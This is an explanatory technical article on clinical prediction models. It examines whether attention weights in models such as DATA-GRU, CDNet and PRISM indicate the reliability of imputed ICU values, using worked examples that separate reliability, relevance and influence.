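# Attention weights as a sign of input reliability in clinical models

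## What do attention weights and imputed values mean in a clinical model?

A clinical prediction model takes a patient's record and returns the probability of some outcome, such as death in hospital or a later diagnosis of heart failure. Most records have gaps, and software usually fills each gap with an estimate, called an imputed value, before the model runs. Many of these models also compute attention weights, which multiply the inputs, or the model's internal representations of them, before the model combines them. A weight near zero shrinks whatever it multiplies, so some researchers read a low weight on an imputed value as a sign that the value is unreliable. Whether they are right depends on how the software filled the gap and how the model learned to use its weights during training.

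Suppose a nurse charts a patient's heart rate every hour for the first 48 hours of intensive care. The team measures lactate, which tends to rise when tissues run short of oxygen, at hours 2 and 9. Nobody records the patient's height. An hourly grid with one column for each of these three variables has 144 cells, and 94 of them are empty.

Real records look much like this. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Compound Density Networks for Risk Prediction using Electronic Health Records*, tabulated the first 48 hours of stays in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. Heart rate was missing 27% of the time, glucose 83%, pH 92% and height 99.8%. Their 17 variables did not include lactate. These rates depend on the time grid and the choice of patients as much as on the variable. Poette, Mouysset and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking imputation strategies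 for missing time-series data in critical care*, found heart rate missing in only 2.7% of hours in MIMIC-IV, the successor database, after they dropped every stay with more than 16 missing hourly values.

### Filling the gaps

The simplest way to fill in a missing value is to carry the last one forward. *Multitask Learning and Benchmarking with Clinical Time Series Data* (Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues, 2017) did this for a MIMIC-III benchmark that many later groups have used, and inserted a preset "normal" value where no earlier one existed. Suppose the example patient's two lactates were 4.1 and 2.6. Hours 3 to 8 are then filled with 4.1, hours 10 to 48 with 2.6, and hour 1 with the preset value. The patient has no recorded height, so the height column holds the preset height for all 48 hours.

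Mean imputation puts the variable's average in every gap. Che, Purushotham and colleagues (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Multivariate Time Series with Missing Values*, write it as

$$x \leftarrow m\,x + (1-m)\,\bar{x}$$

where *m* is 1 for a measured value and 0 for a missing one, and $\bar{x}$ is the mean over the training patients. Replacing $\bar{x}$ with the patient's last measured value gives the carry-forward rule. Their own model, GRU-D, blends the two: it starts from the last value and slides toward the mean as time passes, at a rate it learns for each variable. All three methods return a single number per gap, with no variance attached.

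Multiple imputation fills in the table several times. Each pass predicts the missing entries from the other columns and draws a plausible value at random, so the completed copies differ where the missing values are uncertain. Statisticians would normally analyse each copy separately. For instance, *The impact of magnesium sulfate administration on outcomes in ICU patients* used five copies of a MIMIC-IV extract and pooled the five results by Rubin's rules, which add the disagreement between copies to the ordinary sampling error within each. The variance of an imputed cell is its spread across the copies. Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025), in *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data*, made 30 copies and compared two ways of using them. One averaged the 30 values in each cell before fitting a single prediction model, and the other fitted 30 models and averaged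 their predicted probabilities. The first method discards the spread before the prediction model is fitted.

A Gaussian process supplies a variance directly. It treats a patient's lactate as an unknown smooth curve and assumes that values close together in time resemble each other, to a degree set by a covariance function *k*. Tan, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *DATA-GRU*, fit one to each variable. For a missing time $t_*$, given measured values *X* at times *T*, the estimate and its variance are

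$$\mathrm{mean} = k(t_*)^{\top}\,(K + \delta^2 I)^{-1} X$$

$$\mathrm{variance} = k(t_*,t_*) - k(t_*)^{\top}\,(K + \delta^2 I)^{-1}\, k(t_*)$$

Here *K* holds the covariances among the measured times, $k(t_*)$ holds those between the missing time and each measured time, and $\delta^2$ is the measurement noise. In a simple example, the starting variance is 1, the noise is 0.1, and the only measurement used is the lactate from hour 9. If its covariance with hour 10 is 0.9, the variance there is 1 − 0.81/1.1, or about 0.26. If its covariance with hour 40 is 0.1, the variance there is 0.99, almost the same as with no blood test.

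The second formula does not contain *X*, so once the covariance function is fixed, two patients with blood drawn at the same times get the same variance, even if one is recovering and the other has started to bleed. This imputation variance grows with distance from the nearest measurements and cannot reflect a change in the patient that no measurement caught.

Neural networks can produce variances too. Liu and colleagues' model, CDNet, fills in missing values using a learned mixture of bell curves. The transformer in *Missingness-Aware Prior-Data Fitted Network for Irregular Clinical Time-Series* (Mehdizavareh, Santangelo and colleagues, 2026) returns a mean and a variance for each missing laboratory result.

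An imputation method that estimates its own uncertainty is not necessarily the most accurate. Digitale and colleagues built a complete dataset from the records of 886 children in intensive care, deleted values in 300 different ways, and compared each method's imputed values with the deleted ones. Carrying the last value forward, which gives no estimate of uncertainty, had the lowest error, ahead of a random-forest version of multiple imputation. They had built the complete dataset partly by interpolation, which favors carrying forward, but the ranking held when they scored only values that staff had recorded. Poette and colleagues also found carrying forward far better than using the mean for hourly vital signs, with average errors of 0.52 and 0.95 standard deviations respectively when values went missing at random.

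An average also doesn't show where the errors occur. A wrong number matters most for patients whose mean blood pressure is above 100 or below 65 mmHg, and in those ranges even the two methods that Poette and colleagues examined most closely had typical errors of 15 to 17 mmHg.

### Recording what nobody measured

Once missing values are filled in, a carried-forward 2.6 looks identical to a measured 2.6. The usual remedy is a missingness mask, a second table of the same shape with a one for each measured value and a zero for each filled one. Harutyunyan and colleagues feed each variable to their networks together with its mask. Che and colleagues add a third table with the time since each variable's last measurement, which distinguishes a one-hour-old lactate from a 30-hour-old one. The mask alone can't do this, because a heart rate filled from the previous hour and a height filled from the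 population average both get a zero.

How far an imputed value is likely to miss depends on why it is missing, and statisticians distinguish three mechanisms. If values are missing completely at random, the chance of a gap has nothing to do with the patient, as when a backlog in the laboratory loses some samples. If they are missing at random (an unhelpful name), the chance of a gap depends only on things the record does contain. Sicker patients get more blood tests, for example, and the charted vital signs fully account for who counts as sicker. If they are missing not at random, the chance of a gap depends on the unseen value itself. Digitale and colleagues give the case of a clinician who orders no lactate because the result would probably be normal. In the notation of *Incorporating informatively collected laboratory data from EHR in clinical prediction models*, with *m* for the mask,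 the conditions are

- completely at random: $f(m \mid x) = f(m)$
- at random: $f(m \mid x) = f(m \mid x_{obs})$
- not at random: $f(m \mid x)$ still depends on $x_{mis}$, the values nobody saw.

The last mechanism is easy to confuse with informative missingness, where the presence or absence of a test helps predict the outcome. Either can occur in a record without the other.

When clinicians skip lactate in patients they expect to be well, the measured lactates come disproportionately from patients they were worried about. An imputation method trained on those values will tend to overestimate lactate for everyone else. Low variance doesn't rule out this bias, because thirty imputed values drawn from the same skewed sample can agree closely and all be wrong in the same direction. How much the bias matters in practice is less clear. In Digitale and colleagues' simulations, the amount of missing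 data mattered more than the mechanism behind it, possibly because children in intensive care have so many repeated measurements. *Prediction Pipeline Selection for Incomplete Clinical Data* describes the mechanism as rarely known and often mixed. It cites a review of 46 imputation studies in which the most common choice for simulations, at 63%, was missing completely at random, the least realistic mechanism.

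### From scores to weights

Attention comes in after the filling. A small learned function gives each input a score, a squashing function turns the scores into weights, and the model multiplies and adds. Heo, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty-Aware Attention for Reliable Interpretation and Prediction*, write the general form as

$$c = \sum_j a_j \odot v_j, \qquad \hat{y} = f(c)$$

where $v_j$ is the representation of input *j*, $a_j$ its weight, $\odot$ multiplication entry by entry, and *f* the rest of the model.

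The choice of squashing function changes what a weight means. A softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the weights are positive and share a sum of one. A sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, turns each score *s* into a number between 0 and 1 with no reference to the others, like a separate tap on each pipe. Give heart rate, lactate and height the scores 2, 1 and 0, then raise the heart-rate score to 3 and leave the rest alone:

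| Input | Score | Softmax | Sigmoid | Softmax, heart rate at 3 | Sigmoid, heart rate at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 2 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Lactate | 1 | 0.24 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| Height | 0 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.50 |

Lactate's softmax weight falls by more than half although nothing about lactate has changed, while its sigmoid weight stays the same. A softmax weight is relative to the weights of the other inputs, so it also depends on how many inputs there are. Seventeen variables with equal scores each get a softmax weight of about 0.06, which would look like distrust in a model with three inputs.

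An input's contribution to the weighted sum depends on its value as well as its weight. Models usually receive standardised values, measured in standard deviations from the mean. Suppose heart rate is 0.5, lactate is 3, and height, filled in with the mean, is exactly 0. With the first set of softmax weights, heart rate adds 0.33 to the sum and lactate adds 0.73, even though lactate has the smaller weight. Height adds nothing. When a model applies its weights directly to standardised values, a mean-filled input's own term in the sum is 0 whatever its weight.

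Published models also attach weights to different things. Some weight whole visits, so that all values recorded on one day share a weight, while others weight variables within a visit. DATA-GRU gives each variable its own sigmoid weight at each time, which comes closest to rating a single imputed value. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, divides its input into tokens and computes weights between pairs of them. Mehdizavareh and colleagues make one token for each laboratory test at each time, and their model alternates attention across tests with attention across times. With 13 tests, one pass across tests involves 13 × 13 = 169 weights at a single time point. A missing creatinine has a row of weights for how much each test contributes to it and a column for how much it contributes to each test. After the first pass, its token already contains a mixture of the others.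 Getting a single attention weight for that creatinine therefore requires choosing how to combine these weights.

### RETAIN and the case for interpretation

The idea that clinicians could read attention weights owes a good deal to RETAIN, an early clinical attention model (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016). A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one step at a time and combines everything into a hidden state that is hard to inspect. Choi and colleagues wanted the accuracy of such a network without the opacity, so they used recurrent networks only to produce the weights.

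RETAIN turns each visit's list of codes into a vector by a linear map, so each code adds a fixed set of numbers. Two recurrent networks read these vectors from the latest visit to the earliest, which Choi and colleagues compare to a doctor working back through a chart. The first network produces one score per visit, and a softmax turns the scores into visit weights α. The second produces a vector β for each visit through a tanh, so its entries range from −1 to 1 and can reverse the sign of what they multiply. The model multiplies each visit vector by its α and, entry by entry, by its β. It then sums the results and passes them through a final linear layer and a squashing function to get the probability. Each entry of β applies to one coordinate of the visit vector, and each coordinate mixes many codes, so no entry belongs to a single diagnosis, even though Choi and colleagues call β the variable-level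 weights. They therefore give a separate formula to calculate each code's contribution.

The RETAIN paper tested its model on records from Sutter Health, a Californian hospital network, with 3,884 patients who developed heart failure and 28,903 who did not. RETAIN's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random case above a random control, was 0.8705, compared with 0.8706 for an ordinary recurrent network and 0.7900 for logistic regression. Making the model interpretable therefore seemed not to reduce its predictive performance. The evidence that the interpretation was right was much weaker. It was a worked example of one patient, whose old skin complaints contributed little to the predicted risk while recent heart problems contributed a lot. A cardiologist would expect this, which makes the explanation plausible, but one example doesn't establish that the weights reflect how the model behaves across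 thousands of patients.

The experiment also involved no imputed values, because its inputs were diagnosis, medication and procedure codes, each recorded as present or absent. RETAIN therefore promoted attention as a way to interpret models without having to address whether imputed values were reliable. Later models applied the approach to data where this mattered. In *TA-RNN*, Al Olaimat and Bozdag (2024) filled gaps in Alzheimer's records from the most similar patients, trained a model with softmax weights over visits and over features, and interpreted those weights as identifying the influential visits and features.

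Heo and colleagues had already raised doubts about such weights. The training labels record only whether the patient had the outcome, not where the model should have attended, so the model may put its weights in the wrong place. The problem is worse for imputed values. Training adjusts weights to improve the prediction, so an input can get a low weight because it is inaccurate, irrelevant, or redundant with another input.

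### Reliability, relevance and influence

Reliability is how close a recorded or imputed value is likely to be to the patient's true value. Relevance is how much knowing the true value would help predict the outcome. Influence is how much the model's prediction changes when someone changes or removes the input.

A height measured with a stadiometer is about as reliable as anything in the chart, but it is of very little use in predicting whether the patient will survive the next two days. It is therefore reasonable for a model to give height a weight near zero, and a reader would be wrong to take that weight as a sign that the measurement is unreliable. Conversely, Tan and colleagues note that a score built from imputation variance can rank the quality of values within one variable's series but cannot identify which variables are important.

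Lactate in cardiogenic shock, a failure of the heart to pump enough blood, shows the reverse. *First-day lactate trajectories and subsequent in-hospital mortality in cardiogenic shock* reports a measured lactate in 91% of the first six-hour windows after admission but only 62% of the last windows of that day. Among patients whose lactate stayed high, 32% had gone more than 12 hours without a new measurement by the 24-hour mark. By then, the recorded value may be far from the true one. Yet whether lactate has started to fall is one of the most useful things a clinician could learn about such a patient. A low weight might be a fair response to an outdated value, but it would be wrong to conclude that lactate doesn't matter, and the better response is to measure it again.

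A value can also be reliable and relevant yet have no influence on the prediction. Capillary refill is the time colour takes to return to a pressed fingertip, and a slow refill is a bedside sign of poor circulation. The measurement is missing from 99.78% of entries in the MIMIC-III table, so a model trained on those records may learn almost nothing from it. The prediction may then hardly change when a nurse charts a slow refill.

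It is more dangerous for a value to influence a prediction without being reliable than the reverse. Suppose a patient arrives with a pH of 7.10, the team puts the patient on a ventilator, and nobody repeats the blood gas for eight hours. Carrying the last value forward puts 7.10 in every row until the next test. A model that has learned that a pH this low often precedes death will keep predicting a high risk, even if the true pH returned to normal hours ago. Deleting the filled-in values would sharply lower the predicted risk, so they have a large influence even if they are wrong.

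A variable that is irrelevant to the outcome can still influence a model's prediction if its values are missing in a pattern. If staff record height only before planned operations, for example, an imputed height indicates an emergency admission. The model may then predict a higher risk for patients with imputed heights, even though their actual height has no bearing on survival.

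## How do models turn imputation uncertainty into attention weights?

DATA-GRU and CDNet, two models that predict death among intensive-care patients, calculate attention weights from the variance that an imputation method assigns to each filled-in value, so that less certain values can count for less. RETAIN, the heart-failure model, computed its weights from the codes in a patient's record without measuring how reliable each code was. If low weights indicate unreliable values in any clinical model, they should do so in DATA-GRU and CDNet.

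### DATA-GRU

Tan and colleagues start from the list of times at which staff measured anything at all for a given patient. Their Gaussian process fills in whatever is missing at those times. Every value then gets an unreliability score *u*, which is 0 if staff measured the value and equal to the variance if they did not. The model turns the scores into weights and multiplies:

$$c = 1 - u, \qquad \alpha = \mathrm{sigmoid}(Wc + b), \qquad x' = \alpha \odot x$$

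Here *c* lists the reliability scores of all the variables at one time point, *x* lists their values, and α lists their weights. The model learns the matrix *W* and the vector *b* in training.

The lactate example from the previous section, with its single measurement at hour 9, illustrates these steps. Suppose the measured result was 1.1 standard deviations above average, and that for lactate *W* is 1 and *b* is 0.

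| Lactate | Variance | Score *c* | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 9, measured | 0 | 1 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 0.80 |
| Hour 10, imputed | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.9 | 0.61 |
| Hour 40, imputed | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The weight falls as the variance rises, as Tan and colleagues intended. But the hour-40 estimate, which barely depends on this patient's blood measurements, still has a weight of 0.50. With a *W* of 10 and a *b* of −5, the weights at hours 9 and 40 would be 0.99 and 0.01, so how low a weight can go depends on the values of *W* and *b* the model learned. Most of the drop in the last column comes from the Gaussian process, which pulls its estimate toward the average when no measurement is near. Here it cut the value from 0.9 to 0.1 before the weight was applied.

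Setting *u* to 0 for every measured value assumes that all measurements are reliable. A potassium result can be badly wrong if blood cells burst in the sample tube, but it gets the same perfect score as an accurate result. At best, the weights in DATA-GRU can separate more certain estimates from less certain ones, and estimates from measurements, but they can't be used to detect a bad measurement.

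The model also makes a second version of the record, in which it sets every imputed value to zero and runs the result through a recurrent network with its own weights. Tan and colleagues call this part symptom-aware attention, because the choice of tests reflects the patient's symptoms. A learned layer combines this version with the weighted values before they enter the main network. An imputed lactate value with a weight near zero therefore contributes almost nothing to the weighted version and is absent from the second, but the model still receives the information that lactate was not measured.

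### CDNet

CDNet, from Liu and colleagues, gets its variance from a neural network trained together with the prediction model. Learned placeholder numbers first fill the gaps. A recurrent network reads the record, and a second network converts its hidden state into several bell curves for each value, each with a mean μ, a variance σ² and a share β of the mixture. The model draws a number from each curve and takes the average, weighted by the shares, as its imputed value. For the unreliability score φ it averages the variances in the same way:

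$$\varphi = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if measured} \\ \sum_k \beta_k \sigma_k^2 & \text{if imputed} \end{cases}$$

This sum leaves out any difference between the curves' centres. Suppose two curves have equal shares and a variance of 0.1 each, with one centred a standard deviation below the average and the other a standard deviation above it. The score is 0.1, which suggests a fairly safe estimate. But the full variance of the mixture is 1.1, because the network gives equal weight to a low value and a high one. The average it fills in lies between the two, where neither curve has much probability.

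The way CDNet learns its variances may also make them inaccurate. Liu and colleagues train the imputation on the squared error of a random draw, and a larger variance adds to that error whatever the true value is. This part of the training therefore favours small variances over ones that match the size of the imputation errors.

The weight comes from nearly the same formula as in DATA-GRU, with a softmax in place of the sigmoid:

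$$\gamma = \mathrm{softmax}(W(1 - \varphi) + b)$$

Liu and colleagues then multiply the imputed values by γ and pass the products through another learned matrix and a function that sets negative results to zero. The output fills the gaps in the record, alongside the measured values. Each imputed lactate value the prediction network receives is therefore a learned combination of all 17 weighted variables. The prediction network computes another set of attention weights from the completed values and uses them to combine the record across time.

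The CDNet paper interprets attention weights as a sign of reliability more directly than the other paper does. Liu and colleagues write of the weights on imputed values, "The larger the attention scores, the more reliable the imputed values." They call the whole component a regulariser, meaning that it restrains the model from relying on less trustworthy inputs.

### Better predictions

Both papers measured how much worse the predictions became without the weighting. On MIMIC-III, Tan and colleagues compared a recurrent network that allowed for irregular time gaps with the same network plus the variance-based weights. The weights raised the AUC for predicting death in hospital from 0.893 to 0.913, and the gains ranged from 0.012 to 0.025 across all the prediction horizons tested. On eICU, a database from 208 American critical care units, the gains were smaller, at 0.004 with one day of data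 and 0.010 with six days.

With the first 48 hours of data, CDNet's AUC was 0.754 without the attention regulariser and 0.767 with it. Each figure is an average over ten runs, with a reported spread of 0.012 or 0.013, about as large as the gain. The gains with 24 and 36 hours of data were similar, at 0.016 and 0.014.

These results are decent evidence that the added components help, but much weaker evidence that the weights track reliability, because other things changed at the same time. Tan and colleagues do not describe their comparison network as receiving a missingness mask. The variance-based version receives something very close to a mask, since a score of exactly 1 means that staff measured the value. Some or all of the improvement could therefore come from informative missingness, where the model learns which patients had which tests. A fairer comparison would give both networks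 the mask, or give every imputed value the same variance and check whether the improvement remained. In CDNet, removing the regulariser also removes the learned matrix that follows the weights, so the smaller model loses more than information about which values are doubtful.

A model can also predict well without filling gaps well. In *Uncertainty-Gated Stochastic Sequential Model for EHR Mortality Prediction*, Jun, Mulyadi and colleagues (2020) tested a related network on both tasks. With 5% of the measured values in MIMIC-III hidden, its AUC for death was 0.865, against 0.863 for BRITS, an imputation network that doesn't estimate uncertainty. Its average error on the hidden values was 0.497 standard deviations, much worse than 0.332 for BRITS and barely better than 0.520 for filling in the mean. If a model can match the best predictions with such inaccurate imputed values, a rise in AUC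 is weak evidence that any particular value was accurate or deserved its weight.

### The weights in three patients

Tan and colleagues examined the weights for one patient, who had pneumonia and died 18 days after admission. DATA-GRU had estimated the patient's risk of death at 0.906. The weights were larger at the first several visits, when staff had measured many of the variables. This pattern fits the intended design, but the formula would also produce it from the missingness mask alone.

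Tan and colleagues then ranked the 50 variables by weight. The top five were the Braden score (a nursing scale for the risk of pressure sores), carbon dioxide, an item called "calprevflg", oxygen saturation and red cell distribution width (a measure of how much red blood cells vary in size). They say most of these are closely related to pneumonia, and conclude that the mechanism identifies important variables and gives larger weights to reliable records. For the link to pneumonia, they cite a 2005 paper by Sin, Man and Marrie on carbon dioxide in arterial blood, which is relevant to at most one of the five.

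It is unclear what "calprevflg" records. It is the label of item 742 in MIMIC's *d items* table, which lists everything staff could chart. According to the table's documentation, each label describes what its item represents. Item 742 comes from CareVue, one of the two bedside charting systems behind the database, since items from the other, MetaVision, all have numbers above 220000. The last three letters suggest a flag, a field that is either on or off. If the charting software set this flag for its own purposes, its place in the top five would count somewhat against the claim that the weights find clinically important variables. It would fit better with the claim that they reflect reliability, since software may well fill in a field at times when nurses leave others blank.

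The conclusion also relies on one weight to measure both reliability and relevance, since the learned *W* lets both affect it. Oxygen saturation could rank near the top because staff measured it constantly, because it helps predict death, or both, and the weight doesn't distinguish between these causes.

Liu and colleagues show the first 20 records of two randomly chosen patients, with the weight printed on each imputed value. They observe that less reliable values received lower weights. But those cells were empty in the original record, so nobody knows their true values, and "less reliable" can't mean further from the truth. At most it means that the network gave a value a larger variance, which was already used to compute the weight.

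Neither paper compares the weights with the true errors of individual imputed values. Researchers could do this fairly easily by hiding some measured lactates, letting the model fill them in, and checking whether the estimates with the smallest weights were the furthest off. Jun and colleagues did hide measured values, and they report that the error was highly correlated with the model's uncertainty. This supports the uncertainty estimate but doesn't directly test the weights.

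### When the imputed value gets the larger weight

CDNet's formula can produce weights that go against reliability, but in a simple case the weights follow it. In this example, a measured heart rate has a score of 1, and an imputed lactate has a variance of 0.6 and therefore a score of 0.4. Liu and colleagues do not specify whether the softmax runs across variables or across times, so the example assumes variables. If *W* leaves the scores unchanged and *b* is zero, heart rate, the more reliable value, gets a weight of 0.65 and lactate gets 0.35.

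Now suppose that lactate predicts death better than heart rate does, and that training has produced a *W* that multiplies lactate's score by 4. The softmax then receives 1 for heart rate and 1.6 for lactate, which reverses the weights to 0.35 for heart rate and 0.65 for lactate. Anyone who read the weights as reliability would trust the estimated lactate more than the measured heart rate.

If the laboratory had measured lactate, its score would have been 1. The softmax would then have received 1 for heart rate and 4 for lactate, giving them weights of 0.05 and 0.95. Imputation therefore lowered lactate's weight from 0.95 to 0.65, but lactate started so high that it still outweighed heart rate. Heart rate's weight rose from 0.05 to 0.35, although staff measured heart rate in both cases.

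The next table keeps heart rate measured, with a multiplier of 1, and changes only the multiplier on lactate.

| Multiplier on lactate's score | Lactate's weight if measured | Lactate's weight if imputed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| −4 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

A multiplier of zero removes the variance's effect on the weight, and a negative one gives lactate more weight when nobody measured it. Neither paper rules out these cases. Training adjusts *W* to predict who dies, so the multiplier will take whatever sign and size do that best. If a missing lactate helped predict death, training could make the multiplier negative.

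If DATA-GRU's sigmoid replaces the softmax, raising one weight no longer lowers the others, but the learned parameters can still give a less reliable input more weight. Suppose height has a *b* of −3 because it rarely helps. A perfectly measured height then gets a weight of 0.12, compared with 0.50 for the lactate imputed at hour 40.

*W* can also link one variable's weight to another variable's score. In CDNet it has 17 rows and 17 columns, and only the 17 numbers on the diagonal, out of 289, connect a variable's own score to its own weight. Tan and colleagues do not restrict theirs to the diagonal either. Say a DATA-GRU model subtracts twice lactate's score when it computes the weight for heart rate. The same measured heart rate would have a weight of 0.55 while lactate was imputed with a score of 0.4, and 0.27 once the laboratory measured lactate.

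A value with a small attention weight can still have a large effect on the model's output. Both models pass the weighted values through another learned matrix, which can multiply a variable by 10 after the attention step has multiplied it by 0.1.

A less obvious problem is that a model could learn to predict very well while making little use of the variance as a warning. Suppose each standard deviation of lactate adds one point to a patient's risk score, and a well-fitted Gaussian process fills in 0.1 for a group of patients, with a large variance for each. Some of their true values are much higher and some much lower, but the average is 0.1, so on average lactate adds 0.1 points to their risk. Halving the estimate because of its variance would make the prediction worse, because the Gaussian process has already moved the estimate toward the mean to account for the uncertainty. This argument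 assumes a straight-line effect and an imputation method that is right on average, and both assumptions may fail on real records. It also applies less to CDNet, which fills gaps with random draws, because a smaller weight would usefully dampen the extra noise in each draw.

### What the variance does contribute

A fair argument for reading the weights as a sign of reliability is that the formula includes the variance. An ordinary attention weight can be low for many reasons related to the patient's values. In DATA-GRU, *W* and *b* are the same for every patient, so if two patients have different weights on lactate at hour 10, the difference must come from their reliability scores. Those scores reflect the timing of the measurements, so the weight carries information about how well the record supports an estimate.

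Comparing a patient's lactate weights at hours 10 and 40 is reasonable in DATA-GRU if lactate's multiplier is positive and the other variables' scores don't affect its weight. If the next matrix multiplies lactate by 10, it does so at both hours, so the comparison still holds. Comparing lactate's weight with heart rate's is less safe because each variable has its own multiplier and *b*, which reflect how useful the variable was for prediction.

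A modeller could make the first kind of comparison safe by design. For a sigmoid weight with a diagonal *W*, the effect of a variable's own variance is

$$\frac{\partial \alpha_i}{\partial u_i} = -\,w_i\,\alpha_i(1-\alpha_i)$$

The last two factors are always positive, so the weight falls as the variance rises whenever $w_i$ is above zero. A modeller can guarantee this by setting $w_i = e^{v_i}$ and training $v_i$ without constraints. The same restriction works for a softmax as long as the other inputs' scores stay fixed. To make weights comparable between variables, every variable would need the same $w$ and the same $b$. The attention step could then no longer give lactate more weight than height at the same variance, and the model would have to learn which variables matter in its later layers.

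Jun and colleagues went part of the way. Their weight is

$$\alpha = \exp\{-\max(0,\; Wu + b)\}$$

where *u* is now the standard deviation of the estimate, and they restrict *W* to the diagonal so that each variable's weight depends only on its own uncertainty. They state no restriction on sign. With a *W* of −1 and a *b* of 1, a measured value would get a weight of 0.37 and an imputed value with a standard deviation of 1 would get a weight of 1. The network also appears to take these weights as an extra list of inputs alongside the values, without multiplying the values by them. It can then learn to use the list in any way that helps, so a low number need not shrink the value it belongs to.

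Even with the right constraints, it isn't obvious why a clinician should look at the weight rather than the imputation variance. The model computes the variance first, and for a single variable the constrained weight is just a fixed function of that variance. Any other information in the weight comes from training on the outcome and concerns the input's relevance to it.

### Later uses of the idea

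*Uncertainty-Aware Variational-Recurrent Imputation Network for Clinical Time Series* (Mulyadi, Jun and Suk, 2020) treats imputation uncertainty as a "fidelity score" for each estimate in a network that jointly fills in missing values and predicts death. *PRISM* (2023) combines attention with records of what is missing to produce a confidence score for each feature.

The most similar later clinical method is for brain imaging. Doctors often inject a contrast agent before an MRI scan to make a tumour stand out, but some patients lack that scan. *Uncertainty-aware feature mapping and adaptive inference for brain tumor segmentation* describes a model that synthesises the missing scan's internal features from the available scans. It runs the synthesis ten times, randomly switching off parts of the network each time, and measures how much the results vary at each point in the image. It then converts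 this variance into an attention mask that reweights the synthesised features. As with an imputed lactate, the concern is that the model might treat synthesised data near the edge of a tumour as observed and be misled. The variance measures how much the runs of one network differ, so it can be low even for a feature that the real scan would not have shown.

Outside medicine, *Spatiotemporal graph convolutional network for robust three-dimensional worker pose estimation* uses variance-based attention to limit how much an uncertain body joint, such as an elbow hidden behind a machine, affects the rest of the estimated pose.

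Attention to incomplete inputs can also drop when the model doesn't use variance to calculate it. *T1* (2026), an imputation model tested on electricity-transformer data, learned to attend less to a variable as more of it went missing. The weight dropped by 46% in the first layer, from 0.195 to 0.105, but by only 6% in the last, from 0.165 to 0.155, so how much the model appears to discount missing data depends heavily on which layer a reader examines. The location of the missing data also mattered. In one test sample, hiding 30% of the variable where it fluctuated most cut attention by 10.4%, compared with 7.5% when the same share was hidden where it was steadiest.

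Some newer work doesn't turn uncertainty into a weight. *Impute With Confidence* (2025) withholds highly uncertain estimates from the record instead of shrinking them, and tests the effect on predictions of death in intensive care. *Integrative analysis and imputation of multiple data streams via deep Gaussian processes* fills gaps in critical-care data and shows clinicians the uncertainty of each estimate. A doctor looking at the hour-40 lactate would see a wide range of possible values and could order another blood test.

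## Can attention and records of missing data be combined into a confidence score?

PRISM, which predicts death in hospital and readmission within 30 days, fills gaps by carrying the last value forward, so it has no imputation variance to turn into a weight. Instead, it calculates a "feature confidence" for each value from its own attention, how often the variable appears in the dataset, and how long ago staff last measured it in this patient. *PRISM* describes this score as representing "the reliability of the input feature values". But the score also depends on how useful the value is for prediction, so an old value can score higher than a new one.

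### How PRISM calculates confidence

The presence rate, ρ, is the share of records in the dataset that include the variable. If two records in 100 include it, ρ is 0.02 for every patient. The time since measurement, *t*, is specific to the patient. It is zero when staff have just measured the variable and infinite when they have never measured it.

PRISM computes attention from the patient's values. It runs each time-varying variable through its own small recurrent network, so lactate's history stays separate from heart rate's. It then compares each variable's latest state with the states of all the variables at each time, uses a softmax to turn these comparisons into weights, and averages the weights across variables. This gives one number, *a*, for each variable at each time.

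The published equation does not show whether the softmax runs across variables or across times. If it ran across the variables that the model then averages over, *a* would always equal one divided by the number of variables and would carry no information. The rest of this section assumes that *a* can vary, as the developers evidently intended.

For a variable that staff have measured at least once, the confidence is

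$$C = \tanh\!\left(\frac{a}{w}\right), \qquad w = g\,\log\big(e + (1-a)\,t\big)$$

where *g* is a number the model learns for each variable, which the developers call its time-decay ratio. As *t* grows, so does *w*, and *C* falls. The tanh keeps the score below 1. If staff have never measured the variable in this patient, the imputed value must come from other patients, and the formula becomes

$$C = \beta\rho$$

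where β is another learned number.

The presence rate is a poor guide to how accurate a filled-in value is. If the software fills the gap with the average, and patients without a measurement resemble those with one, the typical error is about one standard deviation, whether the variable appears in 5% of records or 90%. A higher presence rate makes the average more precise, but that hardly matters in a dataset of tens of thousands of stays.

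### Old values that outscore new ones

Suppose *g* and β are 1 and time is in hours. A nurse has just taken the patient's temperature, which has a low attention weight. The last lactate measurement is 10 hours old and has a high attention weight. Nobody has measured the patient's potassium, which appears in 30% of the dataset's records.

| Value | Attention *a* | Hours since measured | *w* | Confidence *C* |
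|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.100 |
| Lactate | 0.6 | 10 | 1.90 | 0.305 |
| Potassium | not used | never measured | not used | 0.300 |

The new temperature has a third of the confidence of each of the other two values. Anyone who treated *C* as a measure of reliability would trust a potassium value that nobody measured more than a temperature taken a moment ago.

Lactate scores higher because *a* is in the numerator, and *a* can be large simply because a variable is relevant. Higher attention also makes the score fall more slowly over time, because the formula multiplies the elapsed time by 1 − *a*. Over 10 hours, the score falls by 43% for a value with attention 0.6 and by 59% for one with attention 0.1, and it would not fall at all for a value with attention 1.

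The PRISM paper says that confidence decays sharply as time passes, but the score depends on the logarithm of elapsed time, which grows slowly. With attention still at 0.6, the lactate would need to be about 1,000 hours (six weeks) old before its score fell to that of the new temperature. PRISM predicts death from the first 48 hours of a stay.

The name of the learned number *g* is also slightly misleading. Because *g* multiplies the whole logarithm, a larger *g* lowers the scores of new measurements as well as old ones. Doubling *g* from 1 to 2 lowers a new lactate measurement's confidence from 0.54 to 0.29, but raises the share of that confidence lost over 10 hours only from 43% to 46%.

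In the developers' plot, the learned values of *g* were high for heart rate and pH and low for sex and systolic blood pressure. The developers interpret this as separating signs of acute illness from variables that matter over the long term. But systolic pressure can change within minutes, so a reading should go out of date about as quickly as a heart rate reading. Height also had a high *g*, although an adult's height does not change over 48 hours. The developers attribute this to how rarely height appears in the data. That explanation may be right, but it means that *g* does not measure how fast a reading goes out of date.

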